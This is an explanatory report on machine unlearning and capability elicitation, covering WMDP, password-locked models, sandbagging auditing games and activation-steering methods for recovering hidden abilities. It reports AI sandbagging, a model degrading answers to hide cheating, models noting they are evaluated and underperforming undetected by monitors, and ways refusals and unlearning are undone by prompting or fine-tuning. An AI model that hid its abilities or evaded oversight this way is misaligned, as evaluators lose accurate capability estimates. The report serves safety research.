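# Eliciting Hidden Dangerous Capabilities Before Machine Unlearning and Its Evaluation

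## What are unlearning and elicitation, and in what order are they done?

Machine unlearning means changing a trained AI model so that it loses chosen knowledge or behaviour and keeps the rest. The work that matters for safety mostly concerns large language models, which produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. A model's abilities depend on its weights, billions of numbers that training adjusts until the model predicts its training text well. Developers train on so much text that a model can pick up unwanted knowledge, such as how to handle dangerous viruses or break into a computer network. Training a new model without that text is expensive, so researchers try to edit the trained model's weights instead.

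Elicitation is any method meant to make a model show the full extent of a capability it has, from a better-worded prompt to further training. Developers rely on it in safety testing because a test that misses a capability understates the danger. Although unlearning aims to remove the capabilities that elicitation aims to reveal, some researchers now combine them. In the fullest version of the procedure, they elicit the capability from the original model, compute the unlearning update while the model is showing it, and then try to elicit it again from the unlearned model.

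### What a model does when asked, and what its weights can do

Elicitation is needed because a model's answers can understate its abilities. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) gives working definitions of exhibiting and possessing a capability. A model exhibits a capability when it gives high-quality responses across a representative set of inputs for the task. It possesses the capability when it exhibits it under at least one reasonable prompt, meaning a prompt that does not itself supply the capability. In the paper's example of translating single words from French to English, telling the model to imitate a professional translator is reasonable, but pasting a French–English dictionary into the prompt is not. A capability is hidden from the developer or auditor when a suitable prompt exists but they do not know it.

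Absence is hard to prove under these definitions, because somebody may yet find a prompt that works. Greenblatt and colleagues acknowledge that the definitions also leave out capabilities that only fine-tuning (further training, usually on a small set of examples) would bring out. That omission matters for unlearning, since anyone who downloads a model's weights can fine-tune them. "Dormant capability" therefore has a wider meaning here: a capability stored in the weights that does not show under default prompting, whatever it takes to bring it out. Default prompting means asking the model plainly, with no examples, special prompts or further training.

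*Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI capabilities, concludes from the same gap that a claim about what a model can do describes only one test configuration unless the testers say how they elicited the capability.

Unlearning can target a body of facts, a skill such as programming, or a tendency to behave in a certain way. In *RepSelect*, Sondej, Yang and Mahdi (2026) tested unlearning on hazardous biology, cybersecurity and facts about real people, and also on the tendencies to give abusive responses about animals and to flatter users.

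### Safety unlearning and the deletion of personal data

Unlearning began as a privacy technique. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to have their data erased, but deleting a record from a database does not change a model already trained on it. *Towards Reliable Forgetting* (Xue, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of ways to verify unlearning, describes the classical problem, in which someone asks a developer to remove some of a model's training data. The ideal result is a model indistinguishable from one trained from scratch on the remaining data. Exact methods achieve this by retraining all or part of the model, while approximate methods try to come close with less computation.

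Safety work usually has no such subset. Knowledge that would help someone build a weapon comes from many documents, a lot of them harmless, so a person has to decide which knowledge to remove. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, ask whether forgetting how to make a bomb means blocking only step-by-step instructions or the relevant chemistry as well. They would reserve the term "machine unlearning" for deleting a defined dataset and use words such as "suppression" or "editing" for the rest. Their objection has some merit, because a low score on dangerous questions does not show that a model matches one that never saw the material. Safety researchers still use the term, and this report is about safety unlearning.

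Unlearning private data is also easier than unlearning a dangerous capability, according to *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Barez, Fu and colleagues, 2025). A deletion request names particular data points, but a model that has lost a dangerous capability may rebuild it by combining harmless knowledge it kept.

People who delete personal data from a model can in principle compare the result with a model retrained without that data, but those who remove a dangerous capability usually have only the original model for comparison. The comparison therefore depends a good deal on how well they used elicitation to measure what the original model could do.

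### The sets of examples

For example, to compare unlearning methods, Sondej, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Unlearning with MUDMAN*, tried to remove a harmless ability, writing Python code. They used Python functions from a public code collection as the material to forget and Wikipedia text as the material on which the model should stay the same. They removed programmers' English comments from the code so that the model would not unlearn English too.

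A full experiment needs four sets. The last two rows below extend the Python example in the way that stricter tests require.

| Set | Purpose | Python example |
|---|---|---|
| Forget set | Examples of what the model should lose | Python functions without comments |
| Retain set | Harmless examples on which the model should not change | Wikipedia text |
| Relearning set | Examples like the forget set, for trying to bring the capability back afterwards | Other Python functions |
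| Held-out questions | Measuring the result, and never used in the attempt to bring the capability back | Programming problems absent from the relearning set |

The distinction between the last two rows matters most. If an evaluator fine-tunes the model on the test answers, a high score shows only that the model learned those answers during fine-tuning. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) requires in its formal set-up that the relearning data share no examples with the target content.

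Researchers disagree about what belongs in the retain set. *Reveal and Release* (2025), another attempt to unlearn coding, used school mathematics problems on the grounds that mathematics needs protection because it activates some of the same neurons as coding. In the RepSelect experiments, Sondej and colleagues also matched each retain set to its forget set as closely as they could. But in *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) got better results with general Wikipedia text than with text close to the hazardous subject, which risked reteaching the model what it had just unlearned.

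### The basic objective

Training works by reducing a quantity called the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts a piece of text. For a single token it is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct one. A probability of one half yields a loss of about 0.7, and a probability of one in a hundred yields about 4.6. Unlearning in its basic form raises the loss on the forget set and holds it down on the retain set. *SIMU* (2025) gives the quantity to minimise as

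$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in D_f}\big[\ell(y\mid x;\theta)\big] \;+\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in D_r}\big[\ell(y\mid x;\theta)\big]$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights, $D_f$ for the forget set, $D_r$ for the retain set, and $\ell$ for the loss on a text $y$ that follows a prompt $x$. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average. Because of the minus sign, making the whole expression smaller makes the loss on the forget set larger.

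Gradient difference, which *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* (2024) credits to Liu and colleagues (2022), minimises this expression and is named for the subtraction of one loss from the other. The part that raises the forget loss is gradient ascent, which is ordinary training run in reverse. It has no natural stopping point, because the loss on the forgotten text grows without limit as the text's probability approaches zero, and each step keeps moving the weights. In *Negative Preference Optimization* (2024), Zhang, Lin and colleagues ran gradient ascent without a retain term. The model's general ability quickly fell to zero and it produced gibberish, which they call catastrophic collapse.

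Their alternative, negative preference optimisation (NPO), treats each forget example as a rejected answer and lowers its probability relative to the original model's, pushing less once the probability is already low. Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) works on a model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while processing text. At a chosen layer, RMU pushes the activations for hazardous text towards a fixed random direction and keeps those for harmless text close to their original values.

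Collapse is the extreme form of disruption, the unwanted damage that unlearning does to a model's other abilities. Any method can make a model forget if disruption is unlimited, so a fair comparison sets the same limit on disruption for every method and then measures how much of the target capability each one removes.

### WMDP and the 25% floor

Researchers can compare methods using Python, but they also need to test dangerous subjects without publishing dangerous instructions. They usually use the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), which Li and colleagues released in 2024 together with RMU. It contains 3,668 multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Specialists wrote the questions about knowledge that leads to, is closely related to, or is a component of hazardous knowledge, and removed anything they judged sensitive. The score is therefore an indirect measure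 of dangerous capability, since a model that does well may still be unable to combine that knowledge to build a weapon.

Each question has four options. In the standard format, the model is given the question and options with no worked examples, and its answer is the letter (A, B, C or D) to which it assigns the highest probability. A model with no relevant knowledge would score about 25% by guessing. RMU lowered the score of Zephyr-7B, a small open model, from 63.7% to 31.2% on the biology questions and from 44.0% to 28.2% on cybersecurity. The model's score on MMLU, a broad benchmark of academic subjects, fell only from 58.1% to 57.1%.

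Those are scores under default prompting. A fall to near chance could mean that the knowledge is gone from the weights, or that it is still there but no longer affects which answer letter the model chooses. The headline score alone does not show which explanation is correct. Li and colleagues recognized this problem and ran further checks.

WMDP questions also supply material for the four sets. For biology, Sondej and colleagues (the RepSelect team) used 567 texts to forget, 282 for relearning, 95 held-out examples and 1,000 texts to retain. The forget and relearning counts include three paraphrases for each underlying question.

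### Three places for elicitation

Much of the elicitation in this field uses fine-tuning, which continues a model's training on a chosen set of examples. Full fine-tuning can change every weight. A variant that needs less compute trains only a LoRA adapter, a pair of small matrices added to a frozen weight matrix. Removing the adapter restores the original model exactly.

Before changing the original model, researchers measure how well it performs at its best. For a model that can write Python, for example, they might fine-tune a copy on worked solutions and score it on held-out problems. That score is the elicited baseline against which they will judge the unlearning. Default prompting is not enough to set this baseline. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) argues that a provider's capability evaluation gives only a lower bound on what a model can do. For this reason, at least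 one AI developer's safety rules define capability elicitation to include fine-tuning the model on the capability being tested, in a passage quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025).

In the MUDMAN experiments, Sondej and colleagues gave the original model the same relearning as the unlearned models and used its score afterward as the baseline. On the biology part of WMDP, that baseline was 43.5%, and they counted only scores below it as evidence of removal.

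**Elicitation can come before the unlearning update, to aim it.** An unlearning method computes its update from what happens inside the model as it processes the forget set. Suppose earlier training had left our model writing poor Python on request, with its real skill dormant. The weights behind that skill would then play little part in the computation, and the update might change something else, such as general habits of handling text. In RepSelect, Sondej and colleagues address this by training a temporary LoRA adapter for one pass over the forget set. With the adapter, our model would predict good Python. They compute the unlearning update to the underlying weights while the adapter is active, then discard the adapter.

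The third use of elicitation is to test the unlearned model. *Reveal and Release* reports that its unlearned model solved none of the problems on a demanding Python benchmark at the first attempt. After a result like this, the evaluator acts as an attacker and tries to recover the model's Python ability, either by prompting or by a relearning test, which is more severe. In a relearning test, the evaluator fine-tunes the model on the relearning set and then scores it on the held-out problems.

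An invented example shows how much the choice of comparison can change the verdict on unlearning. Suppose the original model solves 40 of 100 held-out Python problems with default prompting and 60 after fine-tuning. The unlearned model solves 2 with default prompting and 55 after a relearning test with the same amount of training. If we compare the default prompting scores, unlearning seems to have removed almost all of the model's Python ability. If we compare the scores after training, the loss is only 5 problems out of 60, and anyone with the weights and a modest amount of Python code could recover the ability to solve the other 55.

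Even the second comparison needs care, because fine-tuning on Python can also teach Python. Greenblatt and colleagues note that one cannot always tell whether fine-tuning has uncovered an existing capability or restored one that had been removed. For isolated facts, testing on held-out questions largely resolves this, since training on one set of facts should not teach the model a different set. But a skill like programming carries over from one problem to the next, so there is still some doubt about how much of the recovered score reflects ability that remained in the weights after unlearning.

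## Why can a model hide a dangerous capability under ordinary prompting?

A dangerous capability can stay hidden under ordinary prompting because safety training blocks the answer, the test is poorly suited to the model, or the behaviour is too rare to appear in a short evaluation. AI developers report all three in their own released models. A capability can also stay hidden because it depends on a trigger, an earlier attempt at unlearning suppressed it without removing it, or the model underperforms on purpose. Most of the evidence for these last three causes comes from models that researchers built, edited or instructed for an experiment.

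### Safety training that blocks the output

Developers usually finish a language model by training it to refuse harmful requests and avoid writing abusive text. One common method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), uses pairs of responses to the same prompt. It raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, and limits how much the model changes from its starting point.

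To see what this training changes, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, used DPO to make GPT-2 medium, a small early language model, less toxic. They concentrated on its MLP layers, each of which adds up the contributions of 4,096 neurons:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(\mathbf{x})=\sum_i m_i\,\mathbf{v}_i,\qquad m_i=\sigma(\mathbf{k}_i\cdot\mathbf{x})$$

Here $\mathbf{x}$ is the layer's input and $\sigma$ is a fixed function. The vector $\mathbf{k}_i$ determines which inputs activate neuron $i$, $m_i$ is how strongly they activate it, and $\mathbf{v}_i$ is what the neuron then adds to the computation. Some $\mathbf{v}_i$ make insults and swear words more likely.

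DPO barely changed those vectors. Their cosine similarity before and after training was above 0.99, where 1 means an identical direction. Instead, many tiny changes in earlier layers shifted $\mathbf{x}$ so that it activated the toxic neurons less strongly. To check this explanation, Lee and colleagues multiplied just seven of the $\mathbf{k}_i$ vectors by ten. DPO had lowered the model's toxicity score on 1,199 provocative prompts from 0.453 to 0.208, and the scaling raised it back to 0.458. In the conference version, they extended the study to Llama-2 7B and again concluded that DPO bypasses the capability without removing it.

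Their account of the mechanism was incomplete. In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, which Lee co-wrote, Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) took four models that had not yet had DPO and set only their toxic neurons to the activations they would have afterwards. This reproduced between 2.5% and 24% of DPO's effect, depending on the model. Most of the effect came from small shifts spread across all the MLP neurons. When the team copied the shifts of four large groups of neurons into Llama-3.1-8B, its toxicity score fell from 0.496 to 0.278, close to the 0.241 DPO achieved. These results make it less likely that deleting a few neurons would remove toxicity. But the main conclusion still holds, because DPO again barely changed the weights in all four models.

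However, toxicity is a tendency, so a result about swearing does not establish what refusal training does to dangerous knowledge. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) provide more relevant evidence. They looked for weights that support harmful answers but matter little for harmless ones, and set those weights to zero. Zeroing about 0.0005–0.001% of all weights greatly reduced harmful answers, even under jailbreaks (tricks for getting past a model's refusals). The models could still recognise harmful requests and explain the danger. Fine-tuning on harmful examples then restored most of the harmful output, so much of the knowledge must have survived. Some of the recovered answers, though, looked like instructions but had no usable content.

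Orgad and colleagues conclude that safety training teaches a model to refuse but leaves its underlying capabilities unchanged. Their results slightly complicate this conclusion, because harmful generation was much easier to separate from other abilities in safety-trained models than in models that had only been pretrained. This suggests that safety training also reorganized some of what underlies the refusals. The same method did not cleanly separate factual knowledge, so a developer could remove a model's ability to write harmful answers and leave the facts in place.

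It is uncertain how far these findings extend to the largest models. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of safety evaluation, treats the evidence on refusal mechanisms as applying only to the model families that researchers have tested. It also describes work by Qi and colleagues in which safe behaviour depended heavily on the first few tokens of the answer, so forcing the model to begin by agreeing weakened its refusals.

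The same thing can happen to safe behaviour. *Finding and Reactivating Post-Trained LLMs' Hidden Safety Mechanisms* (2026) reports that a model trained for step-by-step reasoning stopped responding safely to harmful prompts, and that pruning neurons related to reasoning restored its safe responses. Later training can evidently leave different kinds of earlier learning inactive in the weights.

### Tests that suit the model badly

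Refusals can lower a model's score on a capability test even when the test isn't meant to measure refusals. In the April 2026 system card (a developer's safety report) for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic reports that models trained to be harmless tend to underperform on its biology evaluations because they refuse. Anthropic therefore also runs these evaluations on a "helpful-only" version, in which further training has removed the safeguards.

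The wording of a prompt can matter just as much. Anthropic asked several models to take a specified action in only 1% of attempts, because a model that can misbehave that rarely might pass a small safety test and still cause harm once millions of people use it. In 4,000 attempts with a plain prompt, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview never took the action. When the prompt suggested writing out a random string and using it to decide, the same models, with unchanged weights, took it 22 and 18 times, against a target of 40. The second prompt supplies part of the method, so it is unclear whether it counts as a reasonable prompt in Greenblatt and colleagues' sense.

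A prompt that works well on one test also may not work on another. Anthropic refined a set of prompts on one collection of covert tasks until the model was caught less often when it attempted them. On a second collection, the same prompts made the model more likely to be caught.

The answer format or a lack of tools can also hide a capability. The standard WMDP format takes the answer letter the model rates most likely, without letting it work through a hard question first. In cybersecurity, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) credits the model with finding and exploiting unknown security flaws without step-by-step human guidance, but only "with the right tools and access". An evaluator who tested it with text prompts alone would greatly underestimate what it can do.

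### Tendencies that rarely appear

With a tendency, the evaluator needs to know how often the behaviour occurs and in what circumstances. If it occurs independently with probability $p$ in each conversation, the chance of seeing it at least once in $n$ conversations is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

In a September 2026 system card, Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 took certain unwanted actions in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. If the rate were one in 10,000, a test of 1,000 conversations would miss the behaviour about 90% of the time, but a million conversations would produce about 100 cases.

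More ordinary conversations will not reveal a behaviour that appears only in unusual circumstances. In RepSelect, Sondej and colleagues list three circumstances that often bring out dangerous behaviour: unusual inputs, a few examples of the behaviour in the prompt, and fine-tuning. The fine-tuning need not be malicious. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on models' internal workings, training on an unrelated task can recover or amplify behaviour that safety training had suppressed, especially with a badly chosen learning rate or number of steps. *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably* (2026) tests for this risk. After suppressing a behaviour, the researchers continue training the model on 6,000 examples of ordinary reasoning and check at intervals whether the behaviour has come back.

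In emergent misalignment, a model fine-tuned on something narrow, such as bad medical advice, starts giving harmful answers to unrelated, harmless questions. Orgad and colleagues found that deleting a small set of weights before fine-tuning reduced this broad misalignment, while the model still learned to give the bad advice. Deleting weights they had identified using one kind of bad advice often had the same effect when they fine-tuned on another. At least part of what the broad misalignment depends on was therefore in the model before fine-tuning.

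### Triggers and shallow unlearning

Training can also make a capability depend on a trigger, such as a particular string in the prompt. An evaluator who does not know the string sees only the weaker behaviour. Researchers build password-locked models this way so that they know which capability is hidden and can check whether an elicitation method finds it.

Released models vary their behaviour with context, but for reasons their developers disclose. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra to refuse more readily when it has flagged a user as potentially high risk, and to apply stricter limits to users under 18. An evaluator whose account carried such a flag might record more refusals than other users would see. All the clear examples of a secret trigger hiding a dangerous capability come from models that researchers built for that purpose.

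Unlearning could itself cause a model to hide a capability. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025), a paper from the UK AI Security Institute with FAR.AI and Anthropic, names shallow unlearning as one way developers could instil sandbagging by mistake. A developer who tries and fails to remove a dangerous capability may end up with a model that only performs as if the capability were gone. Taylor and colleagues add that training a model not to refuse could have a similar result, because a model penalised only for open refusals may learn to give poor answers instead.

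They present both as risks, without a documented case in a released model. Unlearning experiments make the first one plausible. While developing MUDMAN, Sondej and colleagues tried a wide range of approaches. Nearly all of them raised the loss on the forget set, but relearning usually undid this immediately. In the RepSelect experiments, the standard methods did as well as RepSelect at unlearning the tendency to give abusive responses about animals, but relearning completely reversed the standard methods' effect. A developer who then tried unlearning again would start from a model in which the capability was already dormant, and Sondej and colleagues suspect that an ordinary unlearning update cannot target a dormant capability.

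### Deliberate underperformance

A model sandbags when it conceals its true capabilities in an evaluation. *Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks* (Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes sandbagging that a developer induces, by instruction or training, from sandbagging that arises from goals the model has learned. Both differ from openly refusing a task and from being unable to do it.

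They studied the induced kind, comparing four open models under instructions to answer correctly and under incentives to answer wrongly. Under the incentives, attention heads, the components that carry information between tokens, became less closely coordinated within their groups. This held for all four models and for each of four ways of grouping the heads. The differences were small, from 0.31 to 1.66 percentage points on the team's measure of connectivity, but rewording the honest prompt never changed that measure by more than 0.24 points. A model can thus suppress a capability for the length of one prompt without any change to its weights.

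It is harder to establish whether released models do this unprompted. For Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic had another model check 1,000 transcripts of dangerous-capability evaluations for refusals, deliberate errors and similar signs, and a researcher read the twenty it marked as suspicious. Only one looked like possible sandbagging. The model had found the correct answers to a prediction task and could have scored almost perfectly, but it submitted less accurate answers because perfection "would look suspicious". Anthropic does not consider this a central example of sandbagging, since the model was hiding its cheating rather than its ability. Anthropic's monitoring of Claude Mythos 5.1 later in the year found no sandbagging.

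These checks work best on models that write down what they are doing. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra is less likely than its predecessor to put incriminating information into its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. In adversarial tests, Astra could strategically underperform without being detected, but largely because OpenAI had told it to evade monitoring, so the tests don't show whether it is inclined to do this on its own. The news site Transformer reports that Astra was also much more likely than its predecessor to write that it was being evaluated, and that Apollo Research, an independent evaluator, thought this seriously weakened Apollo's own tests.

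### Three explanations for a low score

An evaluator with a low score in hand has to decide among three cases.

| Case | What is in the weights | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Absent | The capability is missing | A model whose developers kept hazardous biology out of its pretraining text |
| Dormant | The capability is there, but the test does not bring it out | GPT-2 after DPO |
| Shown but poorly measured | The capability is there and appears in the output, but the score does not reflect it | A correct answer that a faulty grader rejects |

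A simplified calculation shows why the score cannot decide the matter. Suppose that a model's weights contain the answers to a fraction $k$ of the questions in a four-option test, that it uses this knowledge on a fraction $e$ of those questions, and that it guesses on everything else. Its expected score is

$$\tfrac14+\tfrac34\,k\,e$$

RMU's score of 31.2% on the biology part of WMDP gives $ke\approx0.08$. The model might have lost nearly all its knowledge, so that it knows 8% of the answers and always uses them, or it might have lost very little, so that it knows 80% but uses them only a tenth of the time. A grading fault could also give the same score to a model that answered well.

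Such evaluation faults do occur. OpenAI had to revise GPT-6 Astra's published results on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, because it had misconfigured the evaluation, and Anthropic's automated grader once flagged a submission as incomplete after receiving only part of a long transcript. Even a sensible correction can leave a model's ability uncertain. When OpenAI counts refusals as successes in its dangerous-capability tests, it gets a cautious upper bound on that ability but still doesn't know whether the model would have answered correctly.

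Further training gives better evidence of whether a capability is hidden or absent. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes 6.9-billion-parameter models, pretrained on filtered text, that still resisted malicious fine-tuning after 10,000 steps on 300 million tokens of biothreat material. This is what one would expect if the capability had been absent from the start. By contrast, training on a single correct demonstration, far too little to teach the subject, restored the full performance of every sandbagging model that Taylor and colleagues had built. But the same training sometimes improved models that were not sandbagging, perhaps because one worked example shows what kind of answer the test requires.

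## Which elicitation methods bring out hidden capabilities?

A low score can mean that a capability is hidden or that it is absent, so most comparisons of elicitation methods use password-locked models, whose full ability the researchers know. Fine-tuning on correct answers has the best overall record on these models, though it sometimes fails. In 2026, some methods that edit a model's activations did about as well.

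| Method | What the evaluator does | What the evaluator needs |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Rewords the request, or writes the first words of the model's answer | The ability to send the model text |
| In-context examples | Puts solved examples in the prompt | A few correct answers |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Trains the model to reproduce good answers | Good answers, and access for training |
| Reinforcement learning | Scores the model's own answers and trains it towards the better ones | A reliable way to score answers, and access for training |
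| Activation steering | Edits activations while the model runs, leaving the weights alone | Access to activations, and usually some record of the model answering honestly |

### How a password supplies the ground truth

To make a password-locked model, Greenblatt and colleagues fine-tuned a capable model on two kinds of example. When the prompt $x$ had no password, the model learned to imitate a much weaker model's answer. When the prompt included the password, it learned to give a strong answer. If $x^{*}$ is the prompt with the password added, the training set was

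$$\{(x,\;y_{\text{weak}})\}\;\cup\;\{(x^{*},\;y_{\text{strong}})\}$$

By adding the password, the researchers can measure the full ability, and then check how much of the difference between weak and full performance an elicitation method recovers without it. Tan, Le and Williams-King (2026), in *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms*, express this recovery as

$$R=\frac{a_{\text{elicited}}-a_{\text{locked}}}{a_{\text{honest}}-a_{\text{locked}}}$$

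where $a$ is accuracy on test questions. A method that changes nothing has $R=0$, and one that closes the gap has $R=1$. The value can exceed 1, because training may teach the model something as well as reveal what it knew.

Greenblatt and colleagues point out that this artificial lock may be unusually easy to undo, because its rule is simple and the model learned the strong behaviour recently. A naturally hidden capability might be harder to reach. They tested part of this concern on small models that learned to apply sequences of simple functions. Some models had the lock from the start of training, and others acquired it later through fine-tuning. Both kinds of lock could be undone, but those present from the start took two to four times as many demonstrations.

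### What a few good answers recovered in 2024

Greenblatt and colleagues locked models of about seven billion parameters on four main tasks: writing code, solving mathematics problems, explaining bugs and answering multiple-choice questions. On the tasks with long answers, fine-tuning on a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance, and using 512 demonstrations worked little better than using four. Multiple-choice questions required a few hundred demonstrations. The researchers suggest this is because a single answer letter gives the model less to learn from and is easier to memorise.

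The quality of the demonstrations mattered more than their number. Training the locked models on answers from Llama 7B, a weaker model that made many mistakes, made them outperform Llama 7B but often left them well below their full ability, however many answers were used. This is a problem for developers who elicit a new model's capabilities with an older model's answers, as Anthropic did in testing Claude 3. The problem would be worse for a capability that exceeds what any available demonstrator can do.

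Training on demonstrations of one locked skill also restored others. In a model locked on both coding and mathematics, demonstrations of either skill restored the other, and training on one category of mathematics problem worked as well as training on all of them. This effect usually occurred even when each skill had its own password, though on multiple-choice questions it varied by subject. However, training on demonstrations from a subject outside the lock did little to restore the locked skills.

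Reinforcement learning can help when people can recognise good answers but can't write them. In one version, expert iteration, the locked model attempted 640 problems in each round, and the researchers fine-tuned it on the best 64 solutions. They also tried repeated rounds of DPO, using pairs of the model's own answers. Both methods recovered most of the hidden performance on coding and on explaining bugs, provided that the locked model sometimes succeeded before this training.

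Results in mathematics were worse when the locked model imitated a one-billion-parameter model that was very bad at it. If such a model solves one problem in a thousand, 640 attempts produce on average fewer than one correct answer, and almost everything in the batch of 64 is wrong. When the researchers locked a model to produce random tokens, reinforcement learning failed because it had no successes to reinforce. Starting with some demonstrations of middling quality often solved this problem and reached high accuracy in fewer steps than reinforcement learning alone.

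### The Elicitation Game

*The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter, van der Weij and colleagues, 2025) compared prompting, activation steering and fine-tuning on models that hid either multiple-choice knowledge or coding ability. Some models had ordinary password locks. Others were also trained further with circuit breaking, which changes the model's internal representations as well as its answers when the password is absent.

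*Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, 2026) reports that Hofstätter and colleagues could bring out hidden ability with prompting and fine-tuning but not with steering. On code generation, only fine-tuning worked, so they recommended it.

Later results on the same models show that prompting can be unreliable. When Niyigaba and colleagues put five solved examples in the prompt, a password-locked Mistral model scored 58%. The circuit-broken version scored only 27% with the same examples, but 61% when they wrote the first words of its answer. Another circuit-broken Mistral model scored below 30% with both techniques.

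In-context examples had just as inconsistent an effect on models that the researchers had simply told to underperform. Five examples raised Qwen3-32B's MMLU accuracy from 27% to 73% but lowered Mistral-24B's from 24% to 16%. An evaluator who saw only the second result could easily conclude that Mistral-24B had very little knowledge.

### The auditing game of December 2025

Taylor and colleagues gave evaluators a harder problem by not telling them which models were sandbagging. A red team prepared five models, two of which sandbagged. Cedar underperformed on many tasks, and Oak underperformed only on cybersecurity challenges that required tools. The other three, Baobab, Maple and Yew, were benign. A blue team had to identify which models were sandbagging and on which evaluations.

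In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours and could read transcripts, try prompts and examine activations, but could not train the models. It classified only one of the five models correctly, recognising Oak as a sandbagger. It put the probability of sandbagging above 90% for all three benign models and considered Cedar, the other sandbagger, the only model safe to deploy.

The blue team based most of these judgements on prompting. They tried sixteen system prompts, including Bible verses and instructions to do badly, reasoning that an honest model had no reason to improve when given irrelevant text. But honest models did improve, some more than Cedar. Simple classifiers trained to detect deception in a model's activations gave the right signal on Cedar across many tasks, but they also raised false alarms, and the team did not trust them enough to act on them.

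In the second phase, the blue team had 80 more person-hours and was allowed to train the models. It took one transcript of a stronger model solving a task, fine-tuned the suspect model on it many times over, and kept the version that improved most. Cedar's accuracy rose above the level it reached with its password, and the team raised its estimate of the probability that Cedar was sandbagging from 25% to 96%. It also judged that Maple was not sandbagging. It ran out of time before training Oak on the cybersecurity challenges, and lowered its estimate for Oak from 93% to 49%. In the end, the team classified two of the five models correctly.

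After the game, the researchers ran the missing test. A single demonstration fully unlocked Oak too, raising its score on the cybersecurity challenges by 35 percentage points. Oak's password raised the score by only 13 points, so $R$ is about 2.7, and more than half of the gain from the demonstration must have come from something other than removing the lock. Keeping the version with the highest score on the evaluation also tends to inflate such figures.

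A large gain from training is weak evidence of sandbagging, because some models that were not sandbagging also improved. Baobab improved by 10 points on graduate-level science questions, and a reference model that the blue team knew was not sandbagging improved by 10 points on reasoning tasks. Most models became nearly perfect at tic-tac-toe, because the computer opponent always replied the same way and a model could win by copying the demonstrated moves.

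Taylor and colleagues conclude that sandbagging is easier to remove than to detect. For unlearning, researchers only need to remove it, because they must bring out a capability to target it but do not have to establish why it was hidden.

Two other kinds of training failed. One was anti-refusal training, in which the blue team taught the models to comply with harmful requests. Refusals fell almost to zero, but no model's performance improved and most scores declined. Earlier studies, including the Elicitation Game, had some success with this technique, but Taylor and colleagues note that those studies often used training requests much closer to the evaluation.

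Training on one task to unlock another worked only for Cedar. Training it on a demonstration of a science question raised its score by 17 points on the cybersecurity challenges and by 41 points at tic-tac-toe. Training Oak on a reasoning demonstration raised its reasoning score by 7 points but did not improve its cybersecurity score. This fits the exception in the 2024 results, because Oak's other skills were not locked, so training could improve them without disturbing the lock on cybersecurity.

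The game involved one blue team, and both sandbagging models in the final round came from Llama-3.3-70B. Taylor and colleagues also warn that a model sandbagging because of its own goals might resist training in ways a password-locked model does not.

### Did the 2026 studies rescue steering?

The steering that failed in the Elicitation Game was additive. The evaluator finds the average difference between a model's activations in two conditions, such as honest and sandbagging, and adds some multiple of it while the model runs. Le and colleagues used the same kind of direction but a different edit, which they call reference-grafting. If $h$ is the activation vector at some layer, $v$ is the direction from sandbagging to honest activations (with length 1), and $t^{*}$ is the average honest value along $v$, the edit is

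$$h\;\mapsto\;h-(h\cdot v)\,v+t^{*}v$$

The edit replaces the value of $h$ along $v$ with the honest value. The exact value matters because the lock behaves like a switch. In one small model, the locked state was at −28 and the honest state at +68, and accuracy stayed low until the edit had moved the value about three fifths of the way. Setting the value to zero fell short of that point and recovered only about a third of the gap on average.

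Le and colleagues used an automatic search to choose up to five layers for grafting. Across eleven password-locked models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, this recovered 94–101% of the hidden multiple-choice performance, compared with 90–103% for fine-tuning. On three password-locked models that Hofstätter and colleagues had released, grafting recovered 99%, 94% and 44%. It recovered at least 92% on three models specialised in code, but only 39% on a general-purpose model, which also lost some fluency.

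An edit at a single layer can be enough to recover a hidden capability. Tan and colleagues propose that early layers encode, along a single direction, that the model should underperform, and that a later layer uses this signal to determine the answer. If so, an edit between the two should restore the honest answer, while an earlier or later one should fail. Editing one layer with a graft recovered the capability in 28 of 33 runs on models that sandbagged because of a prompt, fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, with a median recovery of 96%.

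On a circuit-broken model that Le and colleagues built, however, grafting recovered nothing and fine-tuning recovered no more than 19%. On a circuit-broken model from the Elicitation Game, grafting seemed to recover 89% when they scored only the answer letter. But much of the model's text was incoherent, and recovery fell to 35% once they accounted for that. An evaluator who scored only the letter, as the standard WMDP test does, would have missed the incoherence.

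Tan and colleagues restored the capability of circuit-broken models by replaying the activations that a password produces. This method requires a password segment from which to record those activations.

The larger obstacle is obtaining an honest reference, because a real evaluator would often have no honest behaviour to copy. Two to five pairs of honest and sandbagging examples are enough to find the direction, and they need not concern the dangerous subject. A direction from school science questions brought out hidden WMDP biology knowledge. But the examples must come from the same kind of sandbagging. A direction from a model instructed to underperform recovered almost nothing from a model with a trained lock. When Le and colleagues estimated the direction without using the password, recovery dropped to about 28%.

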